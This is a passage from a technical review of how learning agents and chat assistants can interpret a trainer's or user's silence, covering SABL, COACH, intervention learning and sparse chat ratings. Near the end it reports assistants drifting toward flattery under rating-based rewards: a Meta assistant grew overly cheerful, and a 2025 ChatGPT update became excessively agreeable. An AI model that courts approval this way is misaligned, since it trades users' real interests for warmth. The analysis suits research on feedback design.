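| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.93 | −0.49 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.97 | −0.16 |

Rewards and punishments keep their full weight, because an absent trainer gives neither. Only silence loses value, but it never changes direction.

Absences usually last more than one round, which makes long silences much weaker evidence still. Suppose the dog repeats the same move in the same situation, and there is a 20% chance that the trainer is away the whole time. One silence divides the odds that the move is correct by 2.8, and two silences together divide them by 3.7. But ten silences together divide them by only 1.9, and twenty by only 1.2. A trainer who was present would almost certainly have said something by then, so the dog should conclude that she is away. SABL would keep counting each silence as new evidence.

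Taylor Kessler Faulkner and her co-workers have studied absent teachers, but they give the robot information about the teacher's attention instead of having it infer attention from silence. *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2018) extended the policy shaping method of Griffith and colleagues. When the person is watching, the robot either tries actions she hasn't seen yet or repeats ones she has approved. When nobody is watching, it gives priority to approved actions so that it doesn't experiment unsupervised.

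In a simulation, a robot pushed a cup across a table, and a teacher responded to 90% of its actions while attentive and to none while inattentive. When the teacher watched 20 of the 100 attempts, the new method's total reward over the session was 44% higher than that of ordinary policy shaping. The advantage fell to 26% when the teacher watched half the time and to 6% when the teacher watched throughout.

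A trial with a real robot was inconclusive. Ten people supplied usable data and sat behind a curtain during the periods of inattention. The new method scored slightly higher in the laboratory, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.79). The gap was larger after learning continued in simulation, but it was still not significant (p = 0.085).

The method also depends on praise. An action counts as approved only if it has received more positive than negative feedback, so a punishment-focused trainer could watch a robot do everything right and leave it with no approved actions. The robot would then fall back on ordinary policy shaping whenever the trainer left.

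Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues (2019), in *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping*, point out that earlier methods treat missing feedback the same whether the teacher is absent or is watching and choosing not to respond. Their robot requests attention when it has no known approved action for the current situation and has taken a minimum number of actions since its last request. An overhead camera detects whether someone in a red jacket is standing at the table.

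Twelve people used this system while copying out lists of words. They gave feedback on an average of 3 of the robot's 12 actions, compared with 5.8 when they decided for themselves when to watch. They also copied 78% more words with the system. The robot learned about equally well either way, although 12 actions were probably too few to show a difference. *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* likewise reports that when teacher and student jointly decided when the teacher would give advice, the teacher needed to pay less attention and the student learned a similar amount.

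Asking for attention would also make silence easier to interpret. If the trainer comes when called and then says nothing, she is more likely to be withholding a response than to have missed the action. But detecting a trainer's jacket on camera doesn't establish that she is paying attention. Eye tracking might help. *Attune* (2026), a study of people who supervise several robots at once, found that gaze patterns varied between operators, so a single value of q is unlikely to suit everyone.

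### A trainer whose habits shift

Some trainers change their habits on purpose. Loftin and colleagues quote a volunteer who at first stayed silent after mistakes because the dog was new to the task, then punished them once it had "learned" what to do. The researchers conclude that the meaning of silence can change from disapproval to neutrality or even approval. They suggest extending their model to allow for this, but don't do so.

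As a hypothetical example of such a model, suppose μ+ rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.6 during training, as the trainer tires of praising, while μ− falls from 0.9 to 0.1. With ε = 0.05, one silence changes the log odds of "correct" as follows.

| Point in training | μ+ | μ− | Effect of one silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.90 | −1.82 |
| Halfway | 0.35 | 0.50 | −0.32 |
| End | 0.60 | 0.10 | +1.53 |

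The meaning of silence reverses about 60% of the way through. An agent that still used the starting values at the end would treat approval as strong criticism.

The agent can't infer a trainer's progress from elapsed time, because trainers change at different speeds or not at all. It could infer progress from its own confidence instead, but a wrongly confident agent would then interpret silence as approval and become even more confident.

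A safer model lets the strategy change with a small probability in each round. Losey and O'Malley assume that a person's strategy stays constant, but they mention such a "transition model" as a possible extension, along with a forgetting factor that gives old evidence less weight.

Suppose the agent considers only two strategies, reward-focused (0.1, 0.9) and punishment-focused (0.9, 0.1). The trainer rewards 50 actions that the agent already knows are right, then switches to the punishment-focused strategy and stops rewarding. If the agent assumes that strategies never change, it needs about 60 silences after correct actions before it considers the new strategy more likely. If it allows a 2% chance of a switch in each round, three silences raise the probability of the new strategy to about 85%.

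However, three silences could also mean that she has left the room. The agent can tell the two explanations apart only after it makes a mistake, which a trainer who has switched strategies will usually punish and an absent trainer can't. An agent that allows for changes of strategy but not for absence would mistake an absent trainer's silence for approval.

### Feedback that depends on how the agent is doing

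COACH, the algorithm from *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, offers a reason why a trainer's responses might change. It treats feedback as an action's advantage, which has a formal definition:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the value of taking action a in situation s and then behaving as usual, and V is the average value of the agent's usual behaviour in s. Suppose the correct action is worth 1 and any other is worth 0. If the agent is correct with probability x, V equals x, so the advantage, Q − V, is 1 − x for the correct action and −x for a mistake.

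COACH has no model of when a trainer stays silent. Suppose a trainer responds only when the advantage is at least 0.3 in either direction, because smaller differences aren't worth a key press. Her feedback strategy then changes as the agent learns, even though she keeps following the same rule.

| Agent correct | Advantage of the correct action | Advantage of a mistake | Resulting strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
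| 25% of the time | +0.75 | −0.25 | Reward-focused |
| 50% of the time | +0.50 | −0.50 | Balanced |
| 90% of the time | +0.10 | −0.90 | Punishment-focused |

The first change in the table, from reward-focused to balanced, was also the most common among Loftin and colleagues' volunteers, although there were too few such changes to rule out chance. If trainers do change in this way, SABL's μ values depend on the stage of training as much as on the trainer.

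COACH itself learns nothing from silence. It changes the policy's adjustable numbers, θ, by

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a),

where f is the feedback, α is the step size, π(s, a) is the probability of the action, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to change θ to make the action more likely. Positive feedback makes the action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely. When f is zero, nothing changes. A satisfied trainer can therefore stop praising without wearing away what the agent has learned. But if she is reward-focused, COACH also gets no direct information from her silence after a mistake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extends COACH to neural networks, keeps this rule, with feedback of −1, 0 or 1.

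One of COACH's developers used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. The robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so nearly all of its decisions received no feedback. COACH made up for this by spreading each feedback signal over the robot's recent decisions.

TAMER learned only the three simpler behaviours and tended to forget earlier lessons. In one test, the trainer used many quick rewards to teach the robot to stay still near a ball, and these added up to a large value. A later single reward for staying still lowered TAMER's estimate of that value, and the robot drove off. Under COACH, any reward for staying still makes the robot more likely to do so. This convincingly demonstrates a flaw in TAMER, but it involved one expert trainer and no measured comparison of learning speed.

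The evidence that people judge actions by their advantage is mixed. In the experiment where people watched a dog behave badly, passably or well, they all then rated the same passable first step on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was +9.8 among people who had seen the bad dog and −10.8 among those who had seen the good dog, as the theory predicts. But it was −18.3 among people who had seen the passable dog. The step was no better or worse than that dog's usual behaviour, so its advantage was about zero and the theory predicts a neutral response. These people may have been comparing the dog with the behaviour they wanted, as SABL assumes, or losing patience with a dog that wasn't improving.

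*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a version of COACH settles on a stable policy if the feedback for every action equals its advantage. Trainers who ignore mistakes don't meet that condition, nor do the people who gave −18.3 to a dog that was behaving as usual.

Problems also arise when the trainer gives policy-dependent feedback and the learner expects something else. In *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues (2022) simulated teachers who guided an agent to a goal past forbidden squares. When feedback depended on the agent's current policy, agents that gave weight to distant rewards reached the goal but often entered forbidden squares. Short-sighted agents avoided those squares but rarely reached the goal. Feedback that didn't depend on the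 policy worked better.

Hsiung and colleagues blame a mismatch between the agent, which treated each signal as an evaluation of its latest action, and the teacher, which was judging long-term consequences. The policy-dependent teachers were the only far-sighted ones, so the simulation can't separate the effect of policy dependence from that of far-sightedness.

Recent work treats changing feedback as normal. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes human feedback as the clearest example of a training signal that changes because of the interaction. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning a task, and criticises earlier methods for assuming that a person's behaviour stays fixed. A first-time trainer is also still learning how to train while the agent tries to infer her strategy.

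*Q-OIL* (2026) adds evidence from people who take control of a robot when they think it needs help. Whether or not people stepped in, the robot's chosen actions were almost equally good relative to the best available ones. Instead, people usually stepped in after the robot's progress had stalled or reversed. If trainers also respond to recent progress, silence after a poor action may only mean that the agent has been doing well enough lately. Neither SABL nor ABLUF can represent this, because both tie each response to a single action.

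## Silence from robot supervisors and chat users

In most of the studies so far, the trainer's job was to respond to the agent. A person supervising a working robot steps in only when something seems to be going wrong, so robotics researchers often treat the supervisor's silence as approval. Researchers can infer almost nothing about any single chatbot reply from a user's silence, because people who ask a chatbot for help have little reason to rate its replies.

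### Leaving the robot alone as approval

*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) introduces Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) for a supervisor who can take control of a self-driving car at any time. EIL assumes that she leaves the car alone while its driving is good enough, takes over as soon as it isn't, and hands back control once the car has recovered. She is a perfectly punishment-focused trainer in SABL's terms, except that her silence means an action is acceptable, not that it is the only correct one.

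EIL learns a cost, Q(s, a), for each action in each situation, and the car takes the action with the lowest cost. A drive that ends in a takeover provides three kinds of training example:

1. The driving well before the takeover was good enough, so its cost should be at most zero. The training error is max(0, Q).
2. The last stretch before the takeover was bad, so its cost should be above zero. The error is max(0, −Q).
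3. The supervisor's own actions should cost less than the alternatives. The error is the sum of max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)) over the other actions a′.

After each drive, the program adds the new examples to the old ones and adjusts the costs to reduce the total error. In the experiments, the "last stretch" was 15 steps, or about three metres, because the car planned that far ahead. If the supervisor took over after 50 steps, the first 35 counted as approved and the last 15 as criticised, although she had been silent during all 50. SABL can't reinterpret a silence this way because it processes each round separately.

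In simulation, EIL learned from fewer samples than HG-DAgger, an earlier method that learns only from the supervisor's own driving and ignores her silence. The simulated supervisor followed exactly the rule that EIL assumes. With a real one-tenth-scale car and a human supervisor, the results for a right turn were mixed:

| Method | Samples of the supervisor's driving | Total samples | Jerkiness of the final steering |
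|---|---|---|---|
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

Each sample count is the number of samples a method needed before the car consistently avoided collisions. Using silence didn't make the car safe any sooner, but it made the steering smoother. Spencer and colleagues explain that HG-DAgger learned mostly from emergency recoveries, which are jerky, while EIL also learned from the smooth driving that the supervisor didn't interrupt. This explanation is plausible, but it concerns only one corner and one supervisor.

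Spencer and colleagues also varied the simulated supervisor's threshold for stepping in, and an intermediate threshold worked best. A supervisor who took over too readily kept the car from making mistakes it could learn from, while one who rarely took over taught it almost nothing. EIL treats silence the same way for every supervisor. They suggest that a version of Loftin and colleagues' Bayesian method could infer how long before an intervention the bad driving began, but they leave differences between supervisors to future work.

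### How reluctant is the supervisor?

A supervisor may also stay silent because stepping in is too much trouble. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, build this into a formula:

P(steps in) = Φ(G − c)

G is how much better the supervisor thinks her own action would be than the one she expects from the robot, and c is the effort of taking over. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and reaches one half when G equals c. The table gives the probability of silence for two hypothetical supervisors.

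| Expected gain from stepping in (G) | Silence if c = 1 | Silence if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 16% |

The first supervisor is about five times as likely to stay silent when she has nothing to gain as when she could gain 2, so her silence is good evidence that the robot is doing well. The second supervisor is only about 1.2 times as likely. A robot that assumed c = 1 would badly overestimate how satisfied the second supervisor was.

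The formula uses the action the supervisor expects because she has to decide whether to take over before she sees what the robot does. If the robot then makes an unforeseeable mistake, her silence doesn't mean she approved of it. MILE trains one neural network to represent her expectations and another to choose the robot's actions, using both her takeovers and her silences.

Korkmaz and Bıyık tested MILE on a real robot arm that had to push an eight-sided block through a tight hole while a human supervised. After four rounds of training with three attempts each, the robot succeeded 80% of the time, while the methods they compared MILE with barely improved. In a further study with ten people, MILE predicted takeovers better than a standard neural network did.

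The network of expectations may pick up some differences between supervisors, since it learns from their behaviour. But the researchers set c by hand for each task, so the model treats hesitant and eager supervisors as equally ready to step in. The researchers also note that the model uses only the current moment, whereas people may watch for a while before acting.

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, study the time a supervisor spends watching a robot before correcting it. They used 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. In one of their models, they assume that the robot's behaviour gets steadily worse in the supervisor's eyes until she steps in, so each moment before a correction is worth less than the one before it. Under this assumption, her silence doesn't mean that she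 approves equally of everything the robot has done, because she may already be losing confidence in it.

This model predicted the time left before a correction with an average error of about 0.9 seconds, compared with about 1.2 seconds for a model that learned only from the corrections. It did about as well on people absent from the training data. This is the best evidence here that one interpretation of silence can work for many supervisors, at least in a simple task where everyone wants the same thing. Wang and Fitzgerald didn't test whether fitting the model to each person would improve it. They also used only attempts that people corrected, so the data include no attempts that a supervisor watched to the end without stepping in.

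Takeovers can mislead a robot as well. In *Q-OIL*'s study of eight supervisors, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. A method like EIL treats every takeover as proof that the robot had gone wrong and every correction as an example to copy, so it would learn from many corrections that were no improvement.

### Reactions without a button press

A person who neither presses a button nor takes over may still frown, nod or move something out of the robot's way. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes such reactions from the feedback that Loftin and colleagues infer from a trainer's silence. The two can occur together, as when a trainer withholds a reward and also grimaces.

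Researchers filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's score, so they had a reason to care how it did, but nobody asked them to teach it. A neural network then learned to predict from their facial expressions and head movements which of the three events had just happened.

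Even people found the faces hard to read. Six of the researchers watched the recordings with the events disguised and tried to rank them from best to worst. Five did better than guessing on average, but only one did so reliably. The network also did better than guessing. When ten new people watched a taxi that learned from their faces, the taxi earned more than a randomly driven one in nine cases. Cui and colleagues used one network for everybody, although they expected a network trained for each person to work better. Their viewers also watched the taxi closely, which people busy with their own tasks often don't do.

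In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon, a doctoral student at Yale, describes people who played a version of *Space Invaders* with a small robot and could tell it whether it was helping. They gave little feedback because they were concentrating on the game. In an earlier online version, one player looked confused and upset because she had just lost a life for the first time, but a robot could have taken her expression as criticism. A robot therefore has to work out what a person is reacting to before it can use the reaction.

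After that, Candon stopped trying to learn from reactions alone. Her newer framework combines "good job" and "bad job" buttons with what the person does in a shared task, such as making a pizza. If someone sets aside the item the robot just handed over, it was probably the wrong item at that moment. In July 2025 she was still planning to add faces and gestures. *Towards Better Robot Learners* (Candon, 2025) notes that how people want to work with a robot can change even within one interaction, so a personal model might need continual updating.

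### How often chat users rate replies

Chat assistants usually offer thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but people rarely press them. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. The developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Only 2% of conversations contained a rating.

Developers reacted to many unrated replies in their next message. An automatic classifier found negative feeling in about 7% of turns and positive feeling in about 1%. Nam and colleagues suggest that developers often have to complain or clarify to get a better reply, while a good reply needs no comment. This pattern resembles a punishment-focused strategy, although the counts don't show how many of the replies were good. The classifier agreed with human judges on 75% of the messages they checked.

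When dissatisfied users stop using the assistant, they also stop rating it, so some silences last because the user has left. Developers whose messages were more negative in the first month were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the second, with a correlation of 0.15.

The few people who rate replies may not be typical. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses ratings of Anthropic's assistant Claude, warns that users decide for themselves whether to rate a reply, and may do so mostly when it was unusually helpful or bad.

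### Ratings missing not at random

Statisticians describe data as missing not at random when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. For chat ratings, this means that whether a user rates a reply depends on the rating they would give. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) expect users to rate bad replies more often than good ones. In SABL's terms, μ+ is then higher than μ−.

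In an invented example, 80% of an assistant's replies are good, and users rate 2% of the good replies and 4% of the bad ones. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.98/0.96, or about 1.02. If a user doesn't rate a reply, the probability that it was good rises only from 80% to 80.3%. A programmer who treated that silence as a "like" or a "dislike" would be adding a judgement the user never made.

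The ratings, however, give a distorted average. Out of 10,000 replies, users give 160 thumbs up and 80 thumbs down, assuming they always press the right button. Only 67% of the ratings are positive, although 80% of the replies are good. The same counts also fit other explanations:

| Good replies | Share of good replies rated | Share of bad replies rated | Thumbs up | Thumbs down | Unrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
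| 80% | 2% | 4% | 160 | 80 | 9,760 |
| 67% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 160 | 80 | 9,760 |
| 50% | 3.2% | 1.6% | 160 | 80 | 9,760 |

Silence is slight evidence of a good reply in the first row, no evidence either way in the second and slight evidence of a bad reply in the third. The totals can't show which row is right. I-SABL would use clear cases, in which a trainer has responded to the same action several times, but most chat replies are new and get only one chance of a rating.

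Morandi and Viswanathan found the same difficulty in a test with simulated ratings. The plain average of the ratings missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their statistical model was off by only 4 to 13 points, but only when they gave it rough advance information about how often users give each kind of rating. Without that information, similar models were off by 22 to 33 points. Since the researchers also simulated the users' habits, the test doesn't show how well an operator's estimates would work in practice.

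The method groups conversations by topic and corrects for topics that get too many or too few ratings, but differences between users can still bias the results. Suppose two equally active groups ask about the same topics. One finds 90% of replies good and rates 1% of all replies, while the other finds 50% good and rates 5%. The true average is 70%, but only 57% of the ratings are positive, because five in six come from the less satisfied group. This happens even though, within each group, whether a reply gets rated is unrelated to whether it was good.

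### What developers do with unrated replies

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict whether a reply from Meta's assistant would get a heart, which users gave to about 0.1% of messages. They labeled replies with a heart 1 and all others 0. They raised the share of replies with hearts to 10% of the training data, but this still left about 900,000 zeros in a set of one million examples.

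The model only estimates how likely a reply is to get a heart, so a zero doesn't necessarily mean the reply was bad. But Han and colleagues used this estimate as a reward for training the assistant, so kinds of reply that rarely get hearts scored poorly even if users were happy with them. Hearts were most common in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. The model also sometimes penalised correct refusals.

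In a live test, the version trained hardest for hearts received 28% more of them than the version without this reward. Its tone became more cheerful, and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell somewhat. Too much of this training led the assistant to end messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The increase in hearts shows that even very sparse feedback can change an assistant's behaviour, but a heart measures warmth as well as usefulness.

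In April 2025, an OpenAI update made ChatGPT excessively agreeable, and the company withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably contributed to the problem because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. The statement doesn't describe how the company treated unrated replies, so the episode is evidence about the risks of using ratings, but not about the risks of interpreting silence in any particular way.

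Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, reject the rule that no response means dislike. Their example is copying: a user copies a reply only if she likes it and is also in the habit of copying replies of that kind. If y is the probability that she likes it and t the probability that she would copy a reply she liked, then after she doesn't copy it, the probability that she liked it is

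y(1 − t) / (1 − yt).

If y is 0.8, the probability falls to 62% for a factual answer that users often copy (t = 0.6), but only to 79% for a casual chat reply (t = 0.05). The method estimates y and t together and trains a reward model on the results.

The data show only how often users copy a reply, which depends on y × t. If few people copy a reply, it may be unpopular, or people may enjoy it but have no reason to copy it. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes the method has already estimated these probabilities correctly, and the experiments used simulated responses. Wang and colleagues also let t vary with the prompt and the reply but not with the user, so someone who copies everything and someone who copies nothing get the same t.

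### Does any system learn each user's habits?

A search found no documented chat assistant or robot-supervision system that infers each person's feedback strategy, as I-SABL does. Companies may have such systems that they haven't described.

A system like I-SABL would learn very little from chat ratings alone. The Google developers averaged about 97 turns each over nine weeks but only about half a rating each, so I-SABL would have had no explicit feedback from many of them. Their follow-up messages would have added about seven negative signals and one positive signal per person. That might be enough to start estimating how readily someone complains, provided the system could also tell which uncriticised replies were good.
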